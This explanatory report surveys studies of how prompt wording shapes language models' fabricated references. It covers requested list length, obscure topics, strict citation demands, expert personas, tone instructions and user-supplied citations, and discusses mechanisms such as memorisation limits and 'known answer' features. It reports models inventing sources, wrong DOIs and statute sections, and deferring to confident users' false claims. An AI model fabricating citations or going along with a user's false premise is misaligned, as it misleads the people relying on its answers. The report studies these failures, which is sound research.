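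The later references in a long list are less accurate than these averages. If the first five references in a long list are as accurate as those in a list of five, and the first ten as accurate as those in a list of ten, then Qwen3-30B got 31% of titles right for references six to ten and 17% for references eleven to fifteen. Qwen2.5-32B got 41% and 34% right.

Across all nine models, the error rate was lowest for the first two references in a list and rose sharply at the third. Yuefei Chen and colleagues conclude that models start with the references they have memorized most reliably and soon run out of them. Asking for more references can therefore raise both the number of fabrications and the chance that each entry is wrong.

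*GhostCite*, however, found that the number of references requested had no consistent effect across its 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its prompts requested 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. If reliability falls mostly within the first few entries, lists of these lengths will look much alike. Models also differ, and one that has memorized many works on a topic can list more real references before it runs out. GPT-5.5, for example, gave mostly traceable references in Mobini and colleagues' test, even in lists of 20.

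Neither result establishes how many references are safe to request for every model and topic. But the evidence from the nine open-weight models gives a user who needs two good references reason to ask for two, rather than ask for fifteen and pick the best.

### Obscure and specialised subjects

A prompt's subject also limits the choice of references. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Every prompt told the model to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words with at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the last ten years. Only the subject changed. For each of three disorders, GPT-4o wrote one general overview and one review of digital treatments.

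GPT-4o produced 176 references, and the researchers searched for each one by hand. They found no source for 35 of them, or 19.9%.

| Disorder | General review | Review of digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 fabricated (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Depression, which has by far the largest literature of the three disorders, had the lowest fabrication rate, at 6% across the two reviews. The rates for the other two were 28% and 29%. The specialised review had a much higher fabrication rate than the general one for binge eating disorder but a somewhat lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference between general and specialised reviews could easily be chance.

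The review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder contained only 17 references, although the prompt required at least 20. The model may have stopped when it ran short of plausible references, in which case giving fewer than required kept the fabrication rate down. A single answer isn't enough to establish whether this happened.

Each cell in the table comes from a single answer, and references in the same answer are not independent. If GPT-4o had written each review ten times, the 46% and 24% figures might have been quite different. The low rate for depression is more credible because it holds in both reviews and agrees with Naboulsi's finding that models fabricate less on well-known works.

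The comparison also shows that fabrication depends heavily on factors other than the prompt's demands, since the rate ranged from 3% to 46% under the same requirements for number, date and type of source.

Demands may lead a model to invent references when they leave few works that it can recall and is still allowed to cite, rather than whenever they become stricter. A recent date range excludes many of the works a model recalls best, an obscure subject offers few, and a long list uses them up. A request to survey a broad field can leave more available. This rule fits the results so far, but no experiment has measured how many suitable works a model can recall before changing the demand.

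### Errors in references and errors in claims

Loosening a prompt's citation requirements could reduce fabricated references without making the answer more reliable. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They varied how strictly the prompts constrained citations and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint repository arXiv. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported claims about concepts than to fabricated references.

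One interpretation is that strict rules only make errors easier to find. A model with little information about a subject may write the same doubtful sentence under either prompt, but the strict prompt makes it attach a reference. That could help a careful reader, since looking up a reference is often quicker than testing a general claim.

Adding an invented reference to an unsupported claim leaves the claim unsupported and introduces a second error, which makes the first look well founded. Strict prompts shift errors from claims to references only if the resulting documents contain fewer unsupported claims, counting claims that rest only on invented references as unsupported. A checker who accepts any claim with a reference beside it would report a shift even if the claims had not changed.

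The study is too small to settle this, with only 36 documents from four systems. Its category of "invalid or inconsistent" references also mixes fabrications with wrong details. Still, it gives a good reason to check for both kinds of error when comparing prompts.

### Citation styles and DOIs

Some prompts specify only the format of references. Yuefei Chen and colleagues asked for each reference list in eight citation styles, including APA, Chicago and IEEE. For each part of a reference, such as the title or author names, error rates differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

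This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model had to fill in the same five fields (title, authors, venue, year and DOI) whatever style the prompt named. The test shows that the name of a style makes little difference when the required information stays the same, but not whether a model invents more when it must write a full reference than when it may mention "a 2014 study by Harlow and Singh" in passing.

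Asking for more details gives a model more chances to make mistakes. In Qwen2.5-32B's lists of five references, 45.8% of titles were correct, but only 16.0% of author lists and 10.5% of references as a whole were. Many of the incorrect references could still lead a reader to a real work, so demanding complete details may cause more citation errors without causing more fabrications.

A working DOI does not show that a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' reviews, 33 of the 35 fabricated references came with a DOI. Twelve of those DOIs did not work, but the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Anyone who checked only whether the links worked would have accepted most of the fabrications. Of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for real journal articles, 38% were wrong, so a wrong DOI does not prove that the work is invented.

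None of these studies tested the same request with and without a demand for DOIs. Such a demand might lead a model to cite works it has memorized in more detail, or it might only add an invented DOI to an invented title.

### Statute sections, pages and quotations

The tenant asked for "the specific section"; other prompts demand an exact page, quotation or holding (the point of law that a court decided). No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of such demands by asking a model the same legal questions with and without them. Some studies do measure how often models invent statute sections when a task requires citing them.

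Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law, with a standing instruction to cite specific statute articles. The models cited 1,654 articles, and all but four appeared in an index built from 58 million court decisions. Two of those four were clear fabrications, such as Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the index had cited, and Ovcharov could not determine whether the last had been repealed or had never existed.

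In an earlier version of the same study, however, 15% to 21% of the four models' citations looked invented because the index was built from only about 33,000 decisions. Ovcharov looked up 54 articles that this smaller index had flagged in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were real. High fabrication rates for statutes are therefore suspect until someone checks how complete the index is.

Current models vary widely in how often they invent references. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models the facts of 500 Thai court cases and asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the sections applied. In the closed-book test, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2%. Some small open-weight models invented far more, up to 53.0% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. A task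 that requires exact sections therefore does not lead every model to invent them.

However, a guessed section number can easily match a real section. Ukraine's Civil Code runs to Article 1308, so almost any lower number will belong to a real article, whereas a guessed journal article title will almost never match a real one. A model that guesses a section number therefore tends to cite a real section that doesn't support the claim. The Thai results fit this. Of the 19,815 invented citations across the 33 models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 gave a real law a section it does not have.

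Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the cited sections with those the court had relied on. Their score, out of 1, combines the share of a model's citations that match the court's with the share of the court's sections that the model found. No model scored above 0.60 from memory, not even those that invented almost nothing. Some of the extra sections may be relevant law that the court did not need, so the shortfall may not all be error. Still, the tenant who uses one of the best models should probably worry less about an invented section than about a real section on something else. That assumes the model knows the tenant's local housing law as well as these models know Thai statutes.

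Lawyers often need even more exact references. Some courts insist on pinpoint citations, which give the page of a court opinion on which the relevant passage appears. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which the court told an attorney that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations". A lawyer facing that requirement has good reason to ask a chatbot for pinpoint citations. The study lists wrong pages and altered quotations among the errors to detect, but its researchers inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs to test detection methods, so their data can't show how often a model makes such errors when a user asks for a page or a quotation.

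The same problem arises within statutes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out legal tasks, separates invented sources from "granularity errors", in which the statute and article are right but the paragraph or item is wrong. If the tenant asked for the subsection as well, a model could name the right Act and section but give the wrong subsection, and so the wrong rule. A test that checked only for fabricated sections would mark that answer correct.

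## Expert personas and instructions to sound authoritative

The tenant's demanding prompt opens with "You are a leading authority on housing law". That is only one way to bring authority into a prompt, and it is easy to confuse with others:

- A persona prompt gives the model a role, as the tenant's does.
- A tone instruction sets the manner of the answer: "Be definitive and do not hedge."
- A claim of expertise describes the user: "As a housing solicitor, I need to know ..."
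- A supplied citation puts a source into the question: "According to Harlow and Singh (2014), courts nearly always side with tenants. Is that right?"

Assigning the model a role, instructing it on tone or claiming expertise adds nothing to what it learned about housing law in training. These prompts could still change how much the model recalls, how certain the answer sounds, how often the model abstains and how many references it gives. A model told to act as an authority may write as authorities do, with many citations and few admissions of ignorance. An instruction not to hedge may stop the model from saying "I don't know of a source for this" as well as "probably". A user who claims expertise may get a longer, more technical answer with more references. A citation supplied in the prompt does add information, true or false, which the model can accept, dispute or build on.

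Researchers have tested parts of this, but nearly always by measuring something other than invented references.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

Early tests found that expert roles did not make models' answers more accurate, a benefit that might have justified some risk. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on nine open-weight models. The roles included occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and relationships, such as mother and friend. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge.

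No role reliably did better than using no role, and some roles made some models worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't. Telling a model that it was talking to, for example, a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer. For many questions at least one role led to the right answer, but methods for choosing that role in advance often did no better than picking at random, so roles seem to have changed the answers mostly by chance.

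A more recent study, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), found a clear loss of accuracy. It tested six models with twelve personas, each written in three lengths. Eight personas were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four described a way of behaving, such as that of a critic or a safety monitor. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and to 66.3% with the longest.

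Those percentages can't be averages over all six models. The five models with published scores average 61.1% without an added persona, and no possible score for the sixth would bring the average up to 71.6%. The figures probably describe Qwen2.5-7B alone, which scored 71.7%. The results for individual models vary much more:

| Model | Default prompt | Expert matched to the subject | Average of all twelve personas |
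|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched expert persona scored about as badly as the average persona, so using any persona seems to lower the scores, and the claim to expertise is probably not the cause.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may bring out the instruction-following behavior a model learns in post-training, and so interfere with its recall of facts learned earlier. This fits the findings that longer personas reduced accuracy more and that models with more training to obey system prompts lost more accuracy. But this evidence consists of test scores, and the researchers did not look inside the models for the interference itself.

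With expert personas, Llama's score on social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Forgetting alone should not push a score below chance, so some of the drop may have occurred because the persona changed the form of the answers in a way that the scoring handled badly. The two persona studies also have conflicting results for Qwen2.5-7B, which Zheng and colleagues found insensitive to all 162 of their one-line roles. The exact prompt and the scoring method may matter as much as the role.

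Personas helped with some other tasks. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades written answers out of 10, long expert personas raised the score by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a structured format that the grader scores higher, since the persona adds no facts. When an answer looks more expert but its facts are no better, or are worse, it is harder for readers to decide which references to check.

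On one test, the "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. So a role can make a model decline more often, at least if the role calls for caution. "You are a law librarian who cites only sources you are sure of" might work very differently from "You are a leading authority", though the librarian prompt also contains an instruction about sources.

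These results are only suggestive about fabricated references. Hu and colleagues describe their models as having 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the strongest chatbots of late 2026. A multiple-choice test also includes the right answer among the options and doesn't require the model to produce a reference, so a three-point loss on such a test can't be converted into a rate of invented references.

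### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model wrongly answer a question it normally gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model a large set of trivia and general knowledge questions six times and kept those it answered correctly every time. Then they put a new instruction before those questions and counted the wrong answers.

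With persona prompts, the models answered 4.1% to 5.9% of TriviaQA questions incorrectly, and 9.0% to 12.6% of those from Natural Questions, a set built from different material. The personas are voices in which a user asks for help, including a nervous grandmother and a bartender with "a barrel of questions", rather than expert roles given to the model. The study therefore measures the effect of how a user writes, and provides little evidence about telling a model that it is a professor.

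Other kinds of prompt had similar effects. Instructions to be truthful and exact gave error rates of 4.0% to 5.3% on TriviaQA and 8.2% to 11.9% on Natural Questions. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but answered "Arctic fox" in the second, when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". This doesn't show that asking for accuracy causes errors, because the first test gave the model three worked examples and the second only one, which may account for some of the wrong answers under every prompt.

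Different types of prompt also caused errors on different questions. Of the questions that a model missed under at least one of two prompt types, it missed only 29% to 47% under both. A researcher who compares one expert prompt with one plain prompt could easily mistake this variation for an effect of expertise.

### Instructions about tone

No published experiment appears to have told models to sound certain and then counted their invented references. The evidence is better on how much readers can learn from a model's tone when it has no such instruction.

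In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail. Two raters coded the wording of the answers. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", but only 2.1% used emphatic words like "definitely". Most were plain statements, a category that also included answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely".

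The models hedged more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge is a reason to check. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so the lack of a hedge is little reason to trust an answer. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56, where chance would give 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more cautiously worded than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Every prompt in the study asked for accurate and concise answers, and the request for brevity may have reduced hedging.

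An instruction to be definitive would probably remove even this weak signal. Readers could then find fabricated references harder to doubt, even if the rate of fabrication stayed the same. References already leave little room for hedging. A model will hardly ever write that an article "probably" appeared in volume 12, though it may write that courts "probably" side with tenants.

The tone instruction could also increase fabrication if it stops the model from stating that it can't name a source. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Phare*, a test of chatbots by the company Giskard. They gave 17 models questions based on false stories, some with a neutral system prompt and some with an instruction to be brief. The instruction to be brief made 11 of the models significantly worse at rejecting the false stories, by up to 20%. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not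 necessarily factual answers*, explains that a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a short answer allows. "Do not hedge" might have a similar effect, because a model often needs a cautious sentence to state that a premise is doubtful or that it can't name a source.

### Users who claim expertise or sound sure

Sadi and colleagues also tested whether models treat experts differently. They asked 50 harmless medical questions without stating an identity, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words when no identity was given and between 259 and 268 words otherwise. In their statistical model, stating any identity made answers about 45% longer. Physicians and patients got answers of about the same length, so the increase came from stating an identity rather than claiming expertise.

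Claimed expertise did not reduce safety warnings either. On 50 questions about everyday hazards, such as mixing bleach and ammonia, 90.8% of answers to anonymous users contained a warning, compared with 94.4% for users who claimed to be physicians and 89.6% for those who claimed to be researchers. Neither expert figure differs reliably from the anonymous one. However, a model could keep warning about hazards while no longer admitting when it knows of no source.

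The extra length may matter more for references. Naboulsi found that asking for a longer answer raised the share of answers with a fabricated reference, even when the prompt didn't mention sources. A user who writes "As a housing solicitor" might get more invented references just because the reply is longer. This is a guess, since Sadi and colleagues did not count references.

*How generative artificial intelligence portrays science* counted the references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, gave when questioned from the perspective of people with different attitudes to science. GPT-4 gave 98 references to the "Sciencephiles", 81 to the "Disengaged" and 77 to the "Critically Interested". GPT-3.5 gave the most to the Critically Interested, 63, and the fewest to the Disengaged, 38. The user's profile thus had some effect on the number of references, but the effect differed between the two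 models.

All the fabricated references in that study came from GPT-4, which also gave more references overall than GPT-3.5 (416 compared with 248). GPT-4 gave 116 of its references without an explicit request, and GPT-3.5 gave 13. These unrequested references count against Naser's conclusion that models cite only when a prompt asks them to.

How confident a user sounds can also matter. Phare tested models on conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and other false or disputed claims, presented in three tones. An unsure user asked "Could it be true that ...", a confident one wrote "Many people seem to agree that ..." and a very confident one wrote "I firmly believe that ...". More confidence made 10 of the 17 models significantly less likely to correct the claim, by up to 15%. Dora describes Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama as resistant to this effect, which suggests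 that training can reduce it.

Writing like an expert can have a similar effect to claiming to be one. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (2026) separates explicit expertise from an expert-sounding style, and reports that the style led some models to defer more. A tenant who copies the phrasing of a law firm's letter might then get less pushback than one who writes plainly and claims to be a lawyer.

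This deference could lead to fabricated references when the user is wrong. Suppose the tenant writes, "I'm certain the law caps deposits at two weeks' rent. Which section says so?" and no such cap exists. A model that corrects the tenant needs no citation, but one that goes along with the claim will cite either a section that doesn't exist or a real one about something else. The tone experiments measured only whether models corrected the claim, so they can't show how often models that accept a false claim go on to give a false citation for it.

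### Citations supplied by the user

A user can also cite a source, which may be invented. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built a large benchmark for this case in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. They paired true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations, then compared the responses with those to the same claims without a citation. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response was factually wrong.

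Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim increased errors in all seven models. The increase ranged from 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

Results for false claims were more mixed. Fabricated citations lowered the error rate by 13.9 points in Llama, by 6.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, and by an amount between those two in GPT 5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini. DeepSeek showed no clear change.

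A citation probably made Llama, Claude and GPT more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true. They made fewer errors on false claims but many more on true ones, whereas more careful checking should have reduced errors on both. Claude's error rate rose from 32.1% to 47.1% on true claims and fell from 17.0% to about 10.5% on false ones. If half the claims are true, its overall error rate rises from about 25% to 29%. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which a greater tendency to reject claims can't explain.

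Part of the effect may come from mismatched citations. Khurana and colleagues took half of the citations from a different field than the claim, so a medical journal might appear as the source for a point of law. When DeepSeek judged legal claims, its error rate was 7.0% with citations from law and 35.7% with citations from other fields. It is reasonable to doubt such a source, even if rejecting the claim is a mistake. Ordinary users probably supply better matched sources, so the effect may be smaller for them.

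A made-up article in *Nature* was not consistently more influential than one in an obscure journal. How the citation was presented did matter. Opening with "According to ..." was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the safest for six. Legal claims were the least affected.

An earlier benchmark, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis and Clustering* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), suggested more simply that fabricated citations increase errors, but it tested them only on false claims. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 24.0% to 63.6% with randomly chosen sources and to 61.0% with sources that suited the topic. Two small open-weight models also did worse. In Khurana and colleagues' test, the newer GPT 5.4 mini showed the opposite effect on false claims, so the effect may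 have changed between generations of models, although the prompts and judges also differed. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the answers, and its labels were right only 75.2% of the time on an established test.

Both benchmarks measure errors about the claim, not references the model adds. Mao and colleagues saw models make up further support for a false claim, but their error rates do not separate invented references from other false content. A tenant who pastes in a bad citation from a forum therefore risks a wrong answer and perhaps more bad citations.

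### An experiment on roles and references

The belief that an expert role makes a model invent references rests on indirect evidence, because no published experiment appears to have compared the same requests for references with and without the role. Linardon and colleagues gave GPT-4o the role of an academic researcher in every prompt, so we can't tell from their results what effect the role had. Naboulsi and Naser varied the request for references but not the role.

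A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, would fill the gap. It could start from a plain question and add or leave out each of four sentences:

- a role ("You are a leading authority on housing law");
- a tone instruction ("Be definitive and do not hedge");
- a precision demand ("Always cite the specific section");
- permission to abstain ("If you know of no source, say so").

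That makes 16 prompts. Adding a claim of expertise and a supplied citation would raise the number to 64, so it might be better to test those in a separate experiment.

The combinations matter because the role may have an effect only alongside a demand. Suppose a fabricated reference appears in 10% of answers to the plain question, 12% with the role alone, 40% with the demand alone and 55% with both. The role then adds 2 percentage points without the demand and 15 with it. Statisticians call this 13-point difference an interaction.

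The experiment would need a control for the role, because Hu and colleagues found that arbitrary personas lowered accuracy about as much as expert ones. Some prompts should give the model an irrelevant role of the same length, such as a keen gardener in a coastal town. Each sentence should also come in several wordings, because small changes easily affected the models that Simhi and colleagues tested. The questions should cover famous sources, obscure sources and cases where no source exists. Some should be everyday questions, like the tenant's, that don't ask for a source.

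For each prompt, the researchers should report the per-citation and per-answer rates of invented references, the number of references, the share of answers in which the model abstains, and the share of real references that don't support the claim. They should also check whether the answers are correct.

Such an experiment is affordable. By a common rule of thumb, the number of answers needed on each side of a comparison is

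$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rate of 35% and a difference of 5 points, *n* is 1,456, or about 2,900 answers in total. Half of the 16 prompts contain any given sentence, so every answer helps to estimate the effect of each one. An interaction has a margin of error twice as wide, so detecting one of 5 points takes four times as many answers, about 11,650. A set of 900 questions, the size that Naboulsi used, would give 14,400 answers per model if the model answered each question once under every prompt.

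The results would also help show how an expert role affects citations. If the role interferes with recall, a larger share of citations should be fabricated, even for famous works. If it makes the model less likely to decline to give a citation, fabrications should increase mainly where no source exists. If it only makes answers more academic, it should add references to answers to everyday questions but change little when the prompt already demands a citation.

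## Why a model writes a reference it does not have

The prompts compared so far don't change a model's knowledge, but they do change how often it invents references. An explanation has to cover both how a model can produce a reference to a work that does not exist and why it does so when it could decline.

### From a request to an invented article

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The prompt specified a format with author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages. GPT-4.1 replied with a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

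The article does not exist. Niimi traced two of the surnames to one real work, the start of the title to a second, and the journal to a third. The rest of the title and the numbers are made up.

Nobody observed the computation behind this answer, but writing one token at a time would easily produce it. The requested format makes a surname the likeliest way to begin, and once the model has written one, it is very unlikely to continue with "I know of no such paper". "Raghunathan" is likely to follow "Chitturi" because the two names appear together in real references. The subject of the request makes "RFM" a likely first word for the title, and a real title starts with "RFM and CLV:". Dozens of phrases about customer data would fit after the colon. A journal in the field and numbers of the usual size follow. Each piece suits the text before it, so the reference keeps the familiar format even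 where the model lacks the facts.

Niimi then asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the number of times other works had cited them, which Niimi uses as a rough guide to how often they appear in training text. Accuracy climbed noticeably from about 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word. Those thresholds are based on 81 references to real papers, so they show how citation errors decline as a paper becomes better known and are only indirect evidence of how invention declines.

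Some details of a reference are harder for a model to retain than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right well before journals and page numbers. When Yuefei Chen and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, the models got the full author list wrong most often, with fewer than 14% correct in lists of fifteen references. The two results are compatible because a model can get the first author right and still get the others wrong.

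### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model will make factual errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument is clearest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern helps to predict. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

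Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 80 million are about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly. The other 20 million are each about a different person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, is 20%.

If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, in which case the remaining text doesn't include their birthday. By the same reasoning, if the source produced more statements, about 20% of them would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A base model learns to imitate the source, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should also be for such people. With 365 dates to choose from, it will get nearly all of those wrong.

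The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training statements, and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things occur in its source. In the example the lower limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a well-calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

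The limit depends on the model being calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates its source poorly, so δ is large and the limit no longer constrains it. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, with some loss of calibration.

References also differ from birthdays in that they usually appear in more than one place. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the earlier paper behind this theorem, point out that authors want people to find their work. Even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Few references, apart from very new ones, should therefore appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical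 necessity" for a model to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, because a model must store much more than bibliographies.

Niimi's results support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 garbled references to papers that dozens of others had cited, so the errors more likely come from imperfect memory of facts that appeared several times in the training text than from facts that appeared once. The singleton argument is still useful for understanding prompts. It gives an average over questions like those in the training text, and a user can easily ask harder ones. A user who demands papers from the last two years on a narrow subject is asking for the works that appear least often in that text.

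### Distorted works and invented ones

If a model assembles references from remembered pieces, its false references should often resemble real ones. Naser sorted the citations that failed the strict check by how closely each matched its nearest database record, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Naser's label | Match score | Share of failed citations | Share with "probable real" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
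| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% | |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31.0% | 74% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% | 14% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real works and seldom invent from nothing. The largest class, "probable real", can't support this conclusion about fabricated references, because nearly all the citations Naser checked in it did exist, so they are mostly citation errors. The last column excludes this class, and near misses still make up about three quarters of the rest.

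However, a near miss is not necessarily a damaged copy of the work it resembles. An invented nine-word title might share six words with a real title of the same length. Naser divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two titles, here six by twelve, which earns 30 points. A matching year adds 20 and matching half the surnames adds 10, for a total of 60. In databases as large as the ones Naser searched, an invented title built from a field's stock phrases may well come that close to a real work. Two of the ten models also produced many more distant chimeras, which made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's failed citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, against 1% to 3% for nearly all the others.

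Ansari's study of fabricated references at NeurIPS, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), concludes the opposite, that models "default to invention, not corruption". It classes 66 of its 100 cases as total fabrications. But Ansari began with references already judged fabricated, whereas Naser began with everything a program couldn't confirm. An invented title that resembles a real one could also count as a near miss under Naser's scheme and a total fabrication under Ansari's. In 63 of the 100 cases, the reference was a total fabrication that also sounded plausible for its subject, which either account would predict.

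*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a second audit of references in AI survey papers, found a pattern much like the RFM example. A real method's name appeared with authors, a title, a venue and an identifier that all suited the topic but did not belong together. The audit also warns that the references "cannot show how they were produced". A faulty reference manager or a person working from memory could make some of the same mistakes.

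Repeating a request gives better evidence about the process. Naser ran each prompt three times. Of the citations a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. We would expect this if a well-remembered reference is by far the most likely continuation, but many continuations are about equally likely when the model doesn't remember a reference. The model would then pick a different continuation each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays.

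### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

None of this explains why a model with no good continuation writes a reference anyway instead of a statement that it has none. Some evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model. Researchers look for "features", patterns of internal activity that appear when the text involves a particular concept, then strengthen or weaken them to see how the output changes.

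Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model said basketball, but it declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and allow the model to answer.

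To test this, researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, and the model quite consistently generated the claim that he plays chess. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes generated an answer that expressed uncertainty.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known author, it said it couldn't confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, the model misattributed a real paper rather than inventing one, but both errors involve the same failure to decline.

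Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Activating them for Batson's name made it give a false answer, and stronger activation increased the effect. So these features can affect whether this model answers or declines.

The proposed explanation for the error that occurred without any intervention is that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper. The evidence fits this interpretation, with some exceptions. Activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the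 method captures only a fraction of the computation.

An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), used a related method and found similar signals in a base model. They indicated whether the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film. In the chat version, strengthening or weakening the same signals could make the model refuse questions about people it had facts on, or invent details about unknown people. Signals of familiarity therefore seem to form before post-training, which then connects them to refusal.

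This suggests how a model might get the tenant's question wrong. "Housing law" and the name of a well-known Act are familiar, but the model may not have learned the number of the right section. If familiarity with the subject suppresses the refusal, the model supplies a number anyway. A demand to "always cite" might suppress the refusal further. Both ideas are guesses, because no published experiment appears to have measured these features with and without a citation demand.

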